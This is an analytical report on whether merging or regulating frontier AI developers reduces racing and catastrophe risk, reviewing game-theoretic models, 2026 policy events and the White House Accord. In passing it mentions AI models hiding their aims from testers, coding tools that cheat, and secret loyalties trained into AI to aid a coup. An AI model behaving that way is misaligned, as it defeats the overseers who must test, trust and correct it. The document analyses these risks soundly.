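Consolidation could add developers at the frontier as well as reduce their number. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies combine their computing power, researchers and data to build their own frontier models. The group, which includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, calls these countries "bridge powers". None of them can afford to keep up alone. If they rely on American or Chinese models, a foreign government could cut them off or use their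 data against them. If they avoid those models, their economies and armed forces could fall behind.

The database behind the proposal listed AI computing clusters in October 2025 totalling about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries, which is about a fourteenth of the American total. That ratio is rough because the database misses a great deal. By the end of that year, at least one American lab was using more than the whole American total it listed. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025.

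They propose to look for better algorithms and concentrate on reliable models for industries that can't tolerate errors, rather than match American spending. They also hope to bring researchers home, noting that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure makes the task look easier than it is, because it includes people who were born abroad and have spent their careers at American companies.

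If the plan worked, the new bloc's members would have one project instead of several weaker ones, and the world would have a third bloc at the frontier. American companies would still compete with one another, and they would also compete with the new bloc for staff. MacAskill's proposal would instead put several of the same countries into an American-led project. The effect on the race between blocs would be very different depending on whether these countries' resources strengthened an existing bloc or created another one.

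A third project could raise the overall risk even if it were no more reckless than the others. Rendall and colleagues warn that when several actors can each go ahead alone, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. If each project had an independent 5% chance of building something disastrous, the chance that at least one would do so is 9.75% with two projects and about 14.3% with three.

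Abecassis and colleagues expect the opposite effect. They think many leading researchers would prefer to work somewhere responsible, so other developers would have to improve their safety practices to keep their staff. They call this a "race-to-the-top". They don't examine whether the new project would also make the existing blocs hurry. Their prediction is most plausible if the project gets close enough to the frontier to attract good researchers but not close enough to alarm the US or Chinese government, yet they want it to reach the frontier and perhaps pass it.

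### Whether a faster leader could slow down later

The best reply to the critics is that moving faster now could allow more caution later, which is the idea behind the "burn the lead" plan. Aschenbrenner writes that the West may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety, and that separate labs would have to coordinate to do it. Harris and Harris agree that a longer lead would leave more time to develop ways to control superintelligence. They add that if the project came very close to superintelligence without those methods, going ahead could do more harm than good.

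The strength of this reply depends on what the rival does. In the invented example, the merger lengthened the bloc's lead from two months to five only because the rival still finished in month 15. If the rival pooled its own resources and finished in month 12, the lead would be two months again, and both blocs would have the model three months sooner than if neither had merged. If the rival stole the model in month 10, there would be no lead.

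Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a large lead would last. Catching up tends to be easier than moving the frontier forward, partly because a follower can train its own model on answers from the leader's model. Also, no major lab can yet keep out the most capable state hackers. An intelligence explosion could give the leader a sudden advantage, but that is also when people would be most likely to lose control of the AI.

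The leader would also have to want to slow down. Rendall and colleagues argue that the Trump administration has said it intends to dominate AI and has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would be safe. They add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence first, and would then either accept American rules or lose a conflict whose damage America could bear. Aschenbrenner fears that an authoritarian state would use superintelligence to make its rule permanent, but an American monopoly could give someone in Washington the chance to do the same.

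Harris and Harris don't think speed alone will keep the United States ahead, so they want the national project to work with intelligence agencies to delay China's progress, including through offensive operations from the first day. They accept that this could lead to escalation, but argue that building superintelligence would probably provoke retaliation anyway. If they are right about speed, the project would need sabotage to gain some of the time to slow down, and this would give China another reason to treat the project as a threat.

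## The case for keeping several developers under common rules

A law, like a merger, can stop a company from cutting its tests short for fear that a rival will launch first. In the earlier example, an extra month of testing became worthwhile once a merger removed the $80 million loss from customers leaving for a faster rival. A law requiring every developer to spend the extra month testing would remove the same loss, because no rival could launch first. People who prefer this remedy think a merger should have to produce better results than regulated competition, which is harder than improving on an unrestrained race.

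Merging developers and putting them under common rules affect pace differently. Suppose the invented bloc keeps its three developers and requires six months of testing from each. Training still takes 12 months on separate chips, so the models come out in month 18, whereas a merged project that tests fully would finish in month 10. By month 18 the three developers have each done 150 person-years of safety work, for a total of 450, compared with 250 in the merged project. But if the rival bloc finishes in month 15, the regulated bloc comes second by three months, while the merged project would have come first by five. The rule is therefore most attractive when the bloc already has a long lead or its rival accepts a similar rule.

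### Competition on safety

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made the case for regulated competition in the 2024 Forethought note on whether the West should have just one AGI project. They expect a merger to reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because regulation could also reduce it and because rivalry sometimes rewards caution. A company has a reason to look for faults in its competitors' models. It may publish safety research to look more responsible than its rivals, or build safer systems if customers want them and can tell the difference. In the testing example, the extra month cost a separate company $20 million more than the harm it prevented, so without a law, the month would be worthwhile only if a reputation for care brought in more than $20 million of business.

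Customers can't always tell the difference, though. A programmer soon notices when a coding tool cheats, but ordinary customers can't check whether a model is hiding its aims from its testers. Competition should therefore do more for everyday reliability than for protection against catastrophe. Rival labs have the experts to look deeper, but they can examine only what a competitor has released, and some of the riskiest decisions concern unreleased models. Hadshar and Davidson don't claim to know whether the good effects of rivalry outweigh the bad.

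### Power in a single project

They object to a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any one company has now, and nobody else in the bloc would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models. Companies that compete for customers have to offer better products sooner and at lower prices, which spreads advanced AI through the economy. A monopoly could keep its best model for itself and the government, and everyone else would fall further behind.

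The project would also become closer to the government. A president has limited time and could give more of it to one project than to each of five companies. The project could then draw on the state's other resources, and the two would become less independent of each other.

The worst outcome Hadshar and Davidson fear is a coup that leads to a permanent dictatorship. Someone inside a single project might train its AI to secretly serve them, which Forethought calls a secret loyalty. Having several developers would add two protections that a single project would lack: more independent experts who could discover this, and other companies with AI of similar strength.

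The founders of a monopoly could write limits on its power into law, such as a ban on political lobbying. Hadshar and Davidson consider such limits weaker than competition, because a government can reverse a policy. A company that stops selling its best models loses money to its rivals, but a monopoly that ignores its charter is penalized only if somebody enforces it, and by then the monopoly may be more powerful than the enforcer. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem.

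Keeping several companies doesn't guarantee that power stays dispersed. If one of them automated its own research first, it might get so far ahead that the others no longer mattered. Hadshar and Davidson suggest outside oversight of the leader and giving everyone cheap access to models close to its best. They would also require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best model. This would limit its lead, but each buyer would give spies another place to steal the weights from.

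### A tentative verdict

Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether centralising Western AI development would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it is probably net bad, because it would concentrate power. They think the benefits are probably too small to make up for that danger, because regulation could control much of the racing at home and China would probably respond to a merger by speeding up. They call their note rough and say that nobody should be very confident in a merger.

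They also think the government could protect several companies' models well enough, by providing the security itself or requiring it. A single project would have fewer systems to defend but would attract more serious attacks. Harris and Harris later found that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, which suggests that separate companies were far from that standard in 2025, though it doesn't show that they could never reach it.

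Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge in their note that their verdict could be wrong, for example if only a single project can be made secure, if regulation fails, or if someone designs a project whose limits on power hold. The verdict also depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at less than 10%, but they have not modelled how to weigh that danger against the risk of dictatorship.

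Whether a merger does more good than harm can depend on how high the risk from misaligned AI is to begin with. As a rough calculation, suppose a merger would cut that risk by a fifth but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 3% to 5%. If the risk from misaligned AI starts at 8%, the merger lowers it by 1.6 percentage points but adds 2 points of dictatorship risk, so it is slightly harmful. If the risk from misaligned AI starts at 40%, the merger lowers it by 8 points and still adds 2. Someone who believed the higher figure but otherwise agreed with Hadshar and Davidson should therefore support the merger.

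### Pacing and competition law

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American labs came close to endorsing a common limit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. By then, the July letter from lab employees had 1,386 signatures.

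This is encouraging for people who want to keep the developers separate, but a company that supports a slowdown gives up nothing until one begins. Critics of the idea, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. If only the largest developers could afford to follow the rules, the number of developers would fall even without a merger.

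Competition law makes it difficult for AI companies to agree among themselves to slow down. When rivals agree to hold back better products, their customers lose out, and American antitrust law prohibits many such agreements. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported all this in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

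Several executives can each say that slowing down would be wise without agreeing to do it. Even so, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to stop them from discussing the details a working agreement would need, such as dates and limits on training.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers to a question about this problem in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance may be enough for shared safety standards. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that the Department of Justice already judges qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason". Officials weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. An agreement to delay new models would be harder to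 defend, because customers would be complaining about the delay itself.

Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey a law haven't conspired with one another. Antitrust is therefore a better objection to private pacts than to common rules. It doesn't favour a merger either, because antitrust law also restricts private monopolies.

### The White House Accord

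The September safety accord, officially the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, came eleven days after the lawsuit, on September 29. All five main American frontier developers signed it, along with Nvidia and President Trump. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

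1. Internal controls: the company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team: its members make sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator: this organisation makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
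4. A board committee: independent directors oversee the whole arrangement and receive reports from the teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They left legislation for later, noting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The Accord puts no limit on how fast companies develop AI, and Gan calculates in a model of competing labs that it would not slow the race. The Accord also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. In the third layer, auditors check only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed.

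Auditors may also face competitive pressure. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argues that the Accord needs rules for auditors, because careless firms can otherwise undercut careful ones. If companies can shop around for the quickest and cheapest audit, some of the pressure to cut corners moves from the labs to their auditors.

The framework for the government's voluntary reviews under the June executive order was still unpublished on September 9, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. While such a framework is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether it is strict or whether every developer gets the same treatment.

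The White House was not asking companies to slow down either. Trump also backed more data centres when he presented the Accord, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

In 2024 Hadshar and Davidson thought it "pretty feasible" to regulate the bad effects of racing between Western projects. Two years later, the Accord and the review framework are both voluntary, which makes Hadshar and Davidson's own doubts about regulation look more serious. But this supports a merger less than it may seem to, because, as they point out, a good single project and good regulation would both depend on the US government doing its job well. If a government won't set a limit for five companies, there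 is little reason to expect it to run one project cautiously.

### When two companies would hold back

Companies might restrain themselves even if governments don't set a limit. The economists Fudenberg and Koh study when this would happen. In their model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed between zero and one as safety research and institutions improve. There is no danger as long as neither company's AI is above the threshold. Once the more capable company goes above it, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. The risk of disaster per year, called the hazard, may increase as that company gets further above the threshold.

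A company's profits grow when its own AI improves and shrink by a smaller amount when its rival's does. The companies can race, with both at full speed, or pace, with both moving along the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, pairs of plans that neither company can improve on by changing only its own plan.

To illustrate the result with invented numbers, suppose a year of development at full speed raises a company's profits by 40% and lowers its rival's by 20%. The threshold rises at half speed, and the hazard is the same at any distance above it. Profits then grow by about 20% a year if both companies race and by 10% if both pace. Racing adds 10 percentage points of growth, so for the companies it is worth the danger only if the hazard is below about 10% a year.

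A second cutoff applies when a company is ahead of a rival that will race regardless. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, it gives up half of the 40% growth that comes from its own progress, or 20 percentage points, but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. Slowing therefore benefits the leader, at least for a while, if the hazard is above about 20% a year.

In the paper's notation, *g* is the speed of the threshold, *α* is the gain from a company's own progress and *β* is the loss from its rival's progress. The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and the upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)*α*.

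| Hazard above the threshold, in the example | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Yes | No |
| 10% to 20% a year | Yes | Yes |
| Above 20% a year | No | Yes |

In the middle range, both companies would earn more by pacing, but they may race anyway because each expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh calculate a case in which one company is slightly ahead and exactly at the threshold. It slows down if it expects its rival to catch up and then hold back. If it expects the rival to race forever, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 per unit of its current profits, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once, so it races to avoid losing about 1.5%. In this range, a public commitment without penalties could help if it convinced each company that the other would hold back. A threat to race forever after any breach can also keep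 both companies to the arrangement.

Below the lower cutoff, trust doesn't help, because both companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together. Fudenberg and Koh don't model a merger, but an owner of both companies who cared only about profit would have no reason to pace them either. The only disaster losses in the model are the companies' own profits, so the companies could accept a 5% annual hazard that everyone else would find intolerable. In that case, only a legal limit or an owner with other aims would slow them down.

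In the model, two companies that are level and only a little above the threshold would pause until safety caught up. If they were far above it, they would lose too much growth by waiting and stay in danger for too long, so they would keep racing. The model therefore supports agreeing on restraint early. Faster safety progress and more patient owners also make restraint easier to sustain.

### Why hidden models make restraint harder

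Labs usually have more capable models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by adding a fixed delay between developing a model and releasing it. A company that breaks the arrangement can then race during the delay without its rival noticing. In the example, if the delay is six months and the rival is moving at half speed, the company would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. It would keep that lead after the rival discovered the breach and began to race, and its profits would be about 5% higher than if the two had started the race level.

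When the hazard is in the middle range, companies can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. If they discount future profits by 30% a year, the paper's formula gives a maximum delay of about three years at a hazard of 15% a year, but only about six months at 11%. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, companies can sustain pacing however long the delay is.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by letting outside evaluators such as METR, which assesses the risks of AI models, follow research inside the labs. Companies could then learn about one another's progress without their executives exchanging plans, which might also reduce the antitrust risk. The auditors that the Accord requires could do this work, but only if they were allowed to share their findings with rival companies.

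The model assumes that there are only two companies and that safety improves at the same speed whatever they do, so racing doesn't take researchers away from safety work. In the version with hidden AI models, an AI model poses no danger until its release, although in practice a lab's own AI agents could cause harm during testing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to the United States and China, but each country would find it much harder to put evaluators in the other's labs.

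### The temptation to break the rules

Supporters of a merger can reply that common rules leave each company with a reason to cheat. If everyone slows down equally, their relative positions stay the same, and as Gan notes, a company that secretly speeds up still improves its chances of winning. The temptation would be strongest near AGI, when a few months' lead could be worth the most. A regulator would have to catch a cheat among five companies before that lead became permanent. A merger would put all five companies' chips under one management, which would have no domestic rival to beat by cheating.

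The strength of this reply depends on what a company would need to hide. A very large training run takes a huge number of chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from companies that could report unusual use. A small team that had found a better algorithm would be much harder to detect. Rules may therefore be enforceable without a merger if progress comes mainly from large training runs, but the case for a merger is stronger if it comes mainly from secret discoveries.

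A merger would not remove every reason to cheat. The merged project's managers might still want to beat a foreign rival or meet a president's deadline, and they could hide test results from their own board. If the companies stayed separate, each would have competitors who would gain from reporting it. Employees who object to what their company is doing can resign and work for another lab, but after a merger the bloc would have no other frontier lab for them to join.

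Hadshar and Davidson mention an arrangement between the two, in which companies would need approval from a central body before training a significantly more capable model. The companies would stay separate and compete to sell their models, but none could legally start a much larger training run without approval to get ahead. The government would gain much of the power to stop development that supporters want from a merger. It could misuse that power, for example by approving only the models of companies that had pleased the president. But the body wouldn't own the most capable AI in the country, so it would be less able to seize power than the single project that Hadshar and Davidson fear.

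## Does having fewer developers reduce racing? Models and experiments

Supporters of a merger expect less racing because there would be fewer developers to race. Economists and AI researchers have modelled this mathematically, and their results differ. In most of the models an extra developer makes the race more dangerous, but in one, two developers are worse than five. Much depends on whether a removed developer's chips and staff disappear or pass to the developers that remain. In a real merger they would pass on, but in most of the models they disappear.

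### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, sets out the model that later work usually cites. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between zero and one, which is also the probability that its AI would turn out safe. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so any increase in safety reduces a team's speed by the same amount. When *μ* is large, the winner depends more on capability than on who skimps on safety.

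How much risk a team will take to win depends on its enmity, *e*, which measures how much it minds losing. A team scores 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI. A team with zero enmity therefore doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

The risk is easiest to work out when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They then all choose the same safety level. A team that goes slightly below that level raises its chance of winning by 1/*μ* for each unit of safety it gives up. Each extra win is worth *es*, the difference between its own safe AI and a rival's. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when *es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so the probability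 of disaster is

1 − *μ*/(*ne*),

or zero if that number is negative.

If *μ* and *e* are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Since *n* and *e* appear in the formula only as a product, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 face the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. A merger that halved the number of teams but doubled the enmity between those left would therefore leave the risk unchanged. This illustrates the critics' worry about higher stakes between blocs.

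An extra team can also lower the risk if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Each team then chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*). A third team adds pressure, but the best of three teams is usually more capable than the best of two, so it can be more cautious. With *μ* at 1 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to three raises the risk from 67% to 75%. With an enmity of 0.1, the risk falls slightly, from about 39% to 37.5%. The third team lowers the risk only if enmity is below one-seventh, which means the teams hardly mind who wins.

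When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader needs to take only enough risk to stop the second team from profitably overtaking it. Its safety level is its lead in capability divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of one. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk is 60%. If it merged with its closest rival and its lead over the next team was 0.5, it could be completely safe. Brundage's argument that a merger would give the leader "breathing room" follows the same reasoning.

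Armstrong and his colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous, and that risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capability. Fudenberg and Koh found nearly the opposite: companies in their model can hold back more easily if they can see each other's progress. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose a safety level only once, so they can't reward a rival's restraint or punish its recklessness.

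Every team in this model draws its capability from the same range, however many teams there are. A merged team is no more capable than an unmerged one, so the model can't show the effect of pooling chips. It also assumes that a team with no rivals gives up nothing by being safe, which critics of a merger doubt. A lone team in the model always chooses perfect safety, because it has no investors to satisfy or presidential deadline to meet.

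### Joint research can mean more research or less

Economists have long asked whether companies do more research together or apart. The standard answer comes from Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). In their model, two companies do research that lowers their production costs, then compete to sell the same product. Each company's research also lowers the other's costs, by a fraction *β* of the amount it lowers its own.

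A company that plans its research alone ignores how its leaked findings help its rival, which pushes it to do less research than would be best for the two companies combined. It also counts every customer it takes from the rival as a gain, which pushes it to do too much. Companies that plan their research together correct for both effects, so they do more research if the first effect was larger and less if the second was.

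Working alone, each company lowers its own costs by

(2 − *β*)*m* / [4.5*bγ* − (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*)],

where *m* measures how profitable the market is before any research, *b* is how fast the price falls as the companies sell more, and *γ* is how fast research gets more expensive. For companies that plan their research jointly, replace 2 − *β* with 1 + *β* throughout. The two formulas give the same answer when *β* is one half. If less than half of each improvement leaks, joint planning reduces research, and if more than half leaks, it increases research.

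With *bγ* at 2 and no leakage, companies that plan their research together do only 44% as much as they would separately. If everything leaks, they do 2.8 times as much. A full merger, in which the companies also stop competing for customers, increases research once leakage passes about 41%.

For AI, this suggests that a merger could slow the labs if they keep their discoveries secret and speed them up if discoveries spread quickly. Labs guard their best methods, but some still get out. Safety discoveries probably spread more than capabilities discoveries, because labs publish some of their safety research and hide their capabilities research. A merger might therefore increase safety work and reduce capabilities work. This is an extrapolation from a model of ordinary manufacturing costs that doesn't include the risk of catastrophe.

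This model always has two companies, and each has the same research costs whether or not it cooperates. The result is therefore about pace, and doesn't cover the savings from putting two companies' chips in one place or what happens when five companies become two.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a real merger more closely because it holds the industry's total resources fixed. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. When more firms share the same total, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

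For example, suppose an industry has 100 engineers, half working on speed and half on safety, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the engineers working on speed. If there are two equal firms, each has 25 engineers on speed, and moving one more from safety raises a firm's chance of winning from 50% to 51% (26 out of 51). If there are five, each has 10 on speed, and the same move raises a firm's chance from 20% to 21.6% (11 out of 51). The move gains a firm 1.6 percentage points instead of 1, so taking people off safety is more tempting when there are five firms.

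There is also a critical number of firms above which they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, while below it they expect to benefit if someone reaches AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that if a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it raced, the firm may as well race and hope to win. That could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want a rule that slows everyone down.

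The critical number also determines how extra resources affect safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety, but above the critical number it makes AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This is the best theoretical support for a well-funded merger, though the funding would also speed up development. Whether five American developers are too many depends on how dangerous AGI is and how much winning is worth, and nobody can measure either.

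Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, and they say the same of limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious government project. In their model, the number of developers isn't enough to predict how dangerous the race will be. A government project that competed with the existing firms would add a developer, but it could still reduce risk if it put safety first and led the others to slow down.

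### When more rivals mean more caution

A year earlier, Polborn, one of the same three economists, had published a model with a very different result, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, two rivals are the worst case, and adding more makes everyone more careful.

Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that hits every player. Only the loosest restrictions determine whether the catastrophe happens, so a stricter player gives up strength without making anyone safer, and it loosens its own restrictions to match. Everyone ends up at the same level, set by the player that most wants to win.

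Additional firms reduce the temptation to take more risk if each brings its own workforce. In the contest with engineers, suppose each firm has 25 people working on speed, so five firms have 125. A firm that moves one more engineer to speed then has 26 out of 126, which raises its chance of winning from 20% to only 20.6%, compared with a gain of about one percentage point when there are two firms. The damage it risks doesn't shrink to match, because, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead". Both contests use the same rule for who wins, but five firms are more reckless than two if they divide a fixed workforce and less reckless if each brings its own.

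In Polborn's numerical example, the risk of catastrophe is only slightly different with three rivals than with two. The example assumes that the most eager player would accept one extra percentage point of catastrophe risk for ten extra points of winning chance, and that having technology 10% stronger than a rival's makes the odds of winning about a third better. At the safest equilibrium, the chance of catastrophe is 6.7% with two players and 6.1% with three. The number of players matters far less than how decisive a small advantage is. If 10% stronger technology makes the odds of winning 17 times better, the chance of catastrophe with two players is about 42%. When the advantage is decisive enough, all players drop all restrictions, even if they value winning very little compared with survival.

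A single player would take no risk, because it would win anyway. Merging five developers into one would therefore remove the danger, but merging them into two would produce the worst case. This is a problem for a plan with one project in each of two blocs, which would leave exactly two players in the world. The effect also depends on which developers merge. If two careful companies combine and the most reckless one stays outside, the reckless one still sets the level of risk for everyone.

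A merger might even lead to earlier releases. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compare separate firms with firms that maximise their joint profit. If being first brings a large advantage, separate firms deploy AI too soon, and they are more likely to do so when their technologies are similar. But separate firms can also wait too long, each hoping to learn from a rival's experiment without taking the risk. A merged company would have no rival to learn from, so it would have to run the experiment itself. The early American labs show little sign of waiting for one another, but such waiting could matter for products that might cause an expensive accident.

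### Gan's racing condition

Gan tries to estimate how much faster labs develop AI when they compete. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab during that period destroys the value of every lab. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% of its compute to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers.

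In Gan's scenario, each month of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by about 8%, but a lab that slows down to do it also spends more months running models that are already dangerous. *V* is the net hazard that one more month of delay would remove. A lab slows down until *V* falls to what Gan calls its hurdle, the level at which another month is no longer worth it. Labs with higher hurdles delay less, so the race is faster.

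The rest of the condition uses four symbols:

- *N* is the number of labs.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a lab values a payoff that comes a month later.
- *κ* (kappa) measures how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by *e* to the power *κ*, where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718.
- *π* is the prize for commercial leadership as a share of everything the labs would be worth together at the end. It has nothing to do with circles.

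If a lab speeds up enough to finish one month sooner, its own AI becomes more dangerous by *V*. In the main version of the model, each lab accounts for 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so the lab's downside from speeding up is a *V*/*N* rise in total hazard.

Finishing a month earlier brings a lab's payoff forward, which is worth *r*, and improves its chance of winning the prize. When all the labs are level, each has a 1/*N* chance, and a one-month lead adds about *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*² to it. Scaled by the size of the prize relative to the lab's value, that increase is worth *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

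The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain:

*V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the racing condition:

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

If a common rule sets one research share for every lab, the labs count the whole hazard and none can get ahead by speeding up, so they stop where *V* = *r*. The racing condition has the extra (*N* − 1)*r* because each lab ignores most of the danger it creates, and the term with *κ* because labs try to take the prize from one another.

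In the main scenario, *r* is 0.25% a month and *κ* is 0.075, so a lab a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds. The prize is worth three times what a lab would be worth without it, so *π* is 0.6 with two labs, 0.5 with three and about 0.43 with four.

| | Hurdle, per month | Compute spent on capabilities | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
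| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These numbers illustrate a scenario and do not forecast what real labs will do. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose *κ* so that three labs would spend half their compute on capabilities. The row for three labs is therefore an input to the model, and the other rows are its predictions. He also tries a lower starting risk of 25%, and the common rule then reduces the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%. The race is much more dangerous than the common rule under either assumption, but the size of the gap changes a lot.

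Setting *N* to 1 in the racing condition gives *V* = *r*, the same as the common rule. Going from three labs to two reduces the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, and going from two to one reduces it by another 47. A merger that leaves one domestic rival would miss most of the benefit. The full benefit depends on the single remaining lab having no foreign rival and being able to wait almost six years. If the common rule may delay AI by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%.

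There are ways to weaken the contest without removing any labs. If a head start were half as useful, three racing labs would have a 49% chance of catastrophe, slightly lower than for two labs in the original contest. If a head start were no use, the chance would be 12%, even though each lab would still ignore most of the danger it imposed on the others. A head start would be less valuable if customers could easily switch to a better model, so a government could weaken the contest somewhat by making it easier to change suppliers.

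### What the condition leaves out

Each lab's compute in this model stays the same however many labs there are, so going from three labs to two removes the third lab's chips. The model therefore shows the effect of having fewer rivals, but not the effect of a merged lab having more chips than either of the labs that formed it. The extra chips would make the merged lab faster at any given research share. The next section adds that effect to the equation.

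The main version of Gan's model assumes that three labs working at a given pace are no more dangerous in total than two, which isolates the effect of competition. In another version, each extra lab adds its own hazard. With the same numbers, the hurdle is then 7.5% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Each lab may therefore slow down a little as the number of labs grows beyond three. The total chance of catastrophe still rises with every added lab in the cases he calculates, from one to five, because there are more places for something to go wrong.

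The labs in Gan's model also pick one research share and keep it throughout the takeoff period. They can't slow down when the danger becomes obvious or stop because a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can do both, which is why two of them sometimes hold back voluntarily, while Gan's labs never reach the pace of the common rule on their own.

How hard labs race also depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of *κ* makes labs settle on putting half their compute into capabilities. When Gan keeps *κ* at 0.075 and shortens the takeoff to 9 or 12 months, three labs put 95% of their compute into capabilities. When the takeoff is that short, an extra month of delay mostly adds a month with a dangerous model, so waiting is worth less.

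### Audits, openness and restraint by one lab

The September White House Accord doesn't change the racing condition, because it doesn't limit how much compute labs spend on capabilities. Its audits could still reduce the danger if they led labs to do more safety work. Gan calculates that if every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, three racing labs would spend all their remaining compute on capabilities and leave none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%.

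Audits that made safety research more productive would have a similar effect. Labs would feel safer and race harder, which would cancel between 26% and 34% of the improvement but still leave a worthwhile gain.

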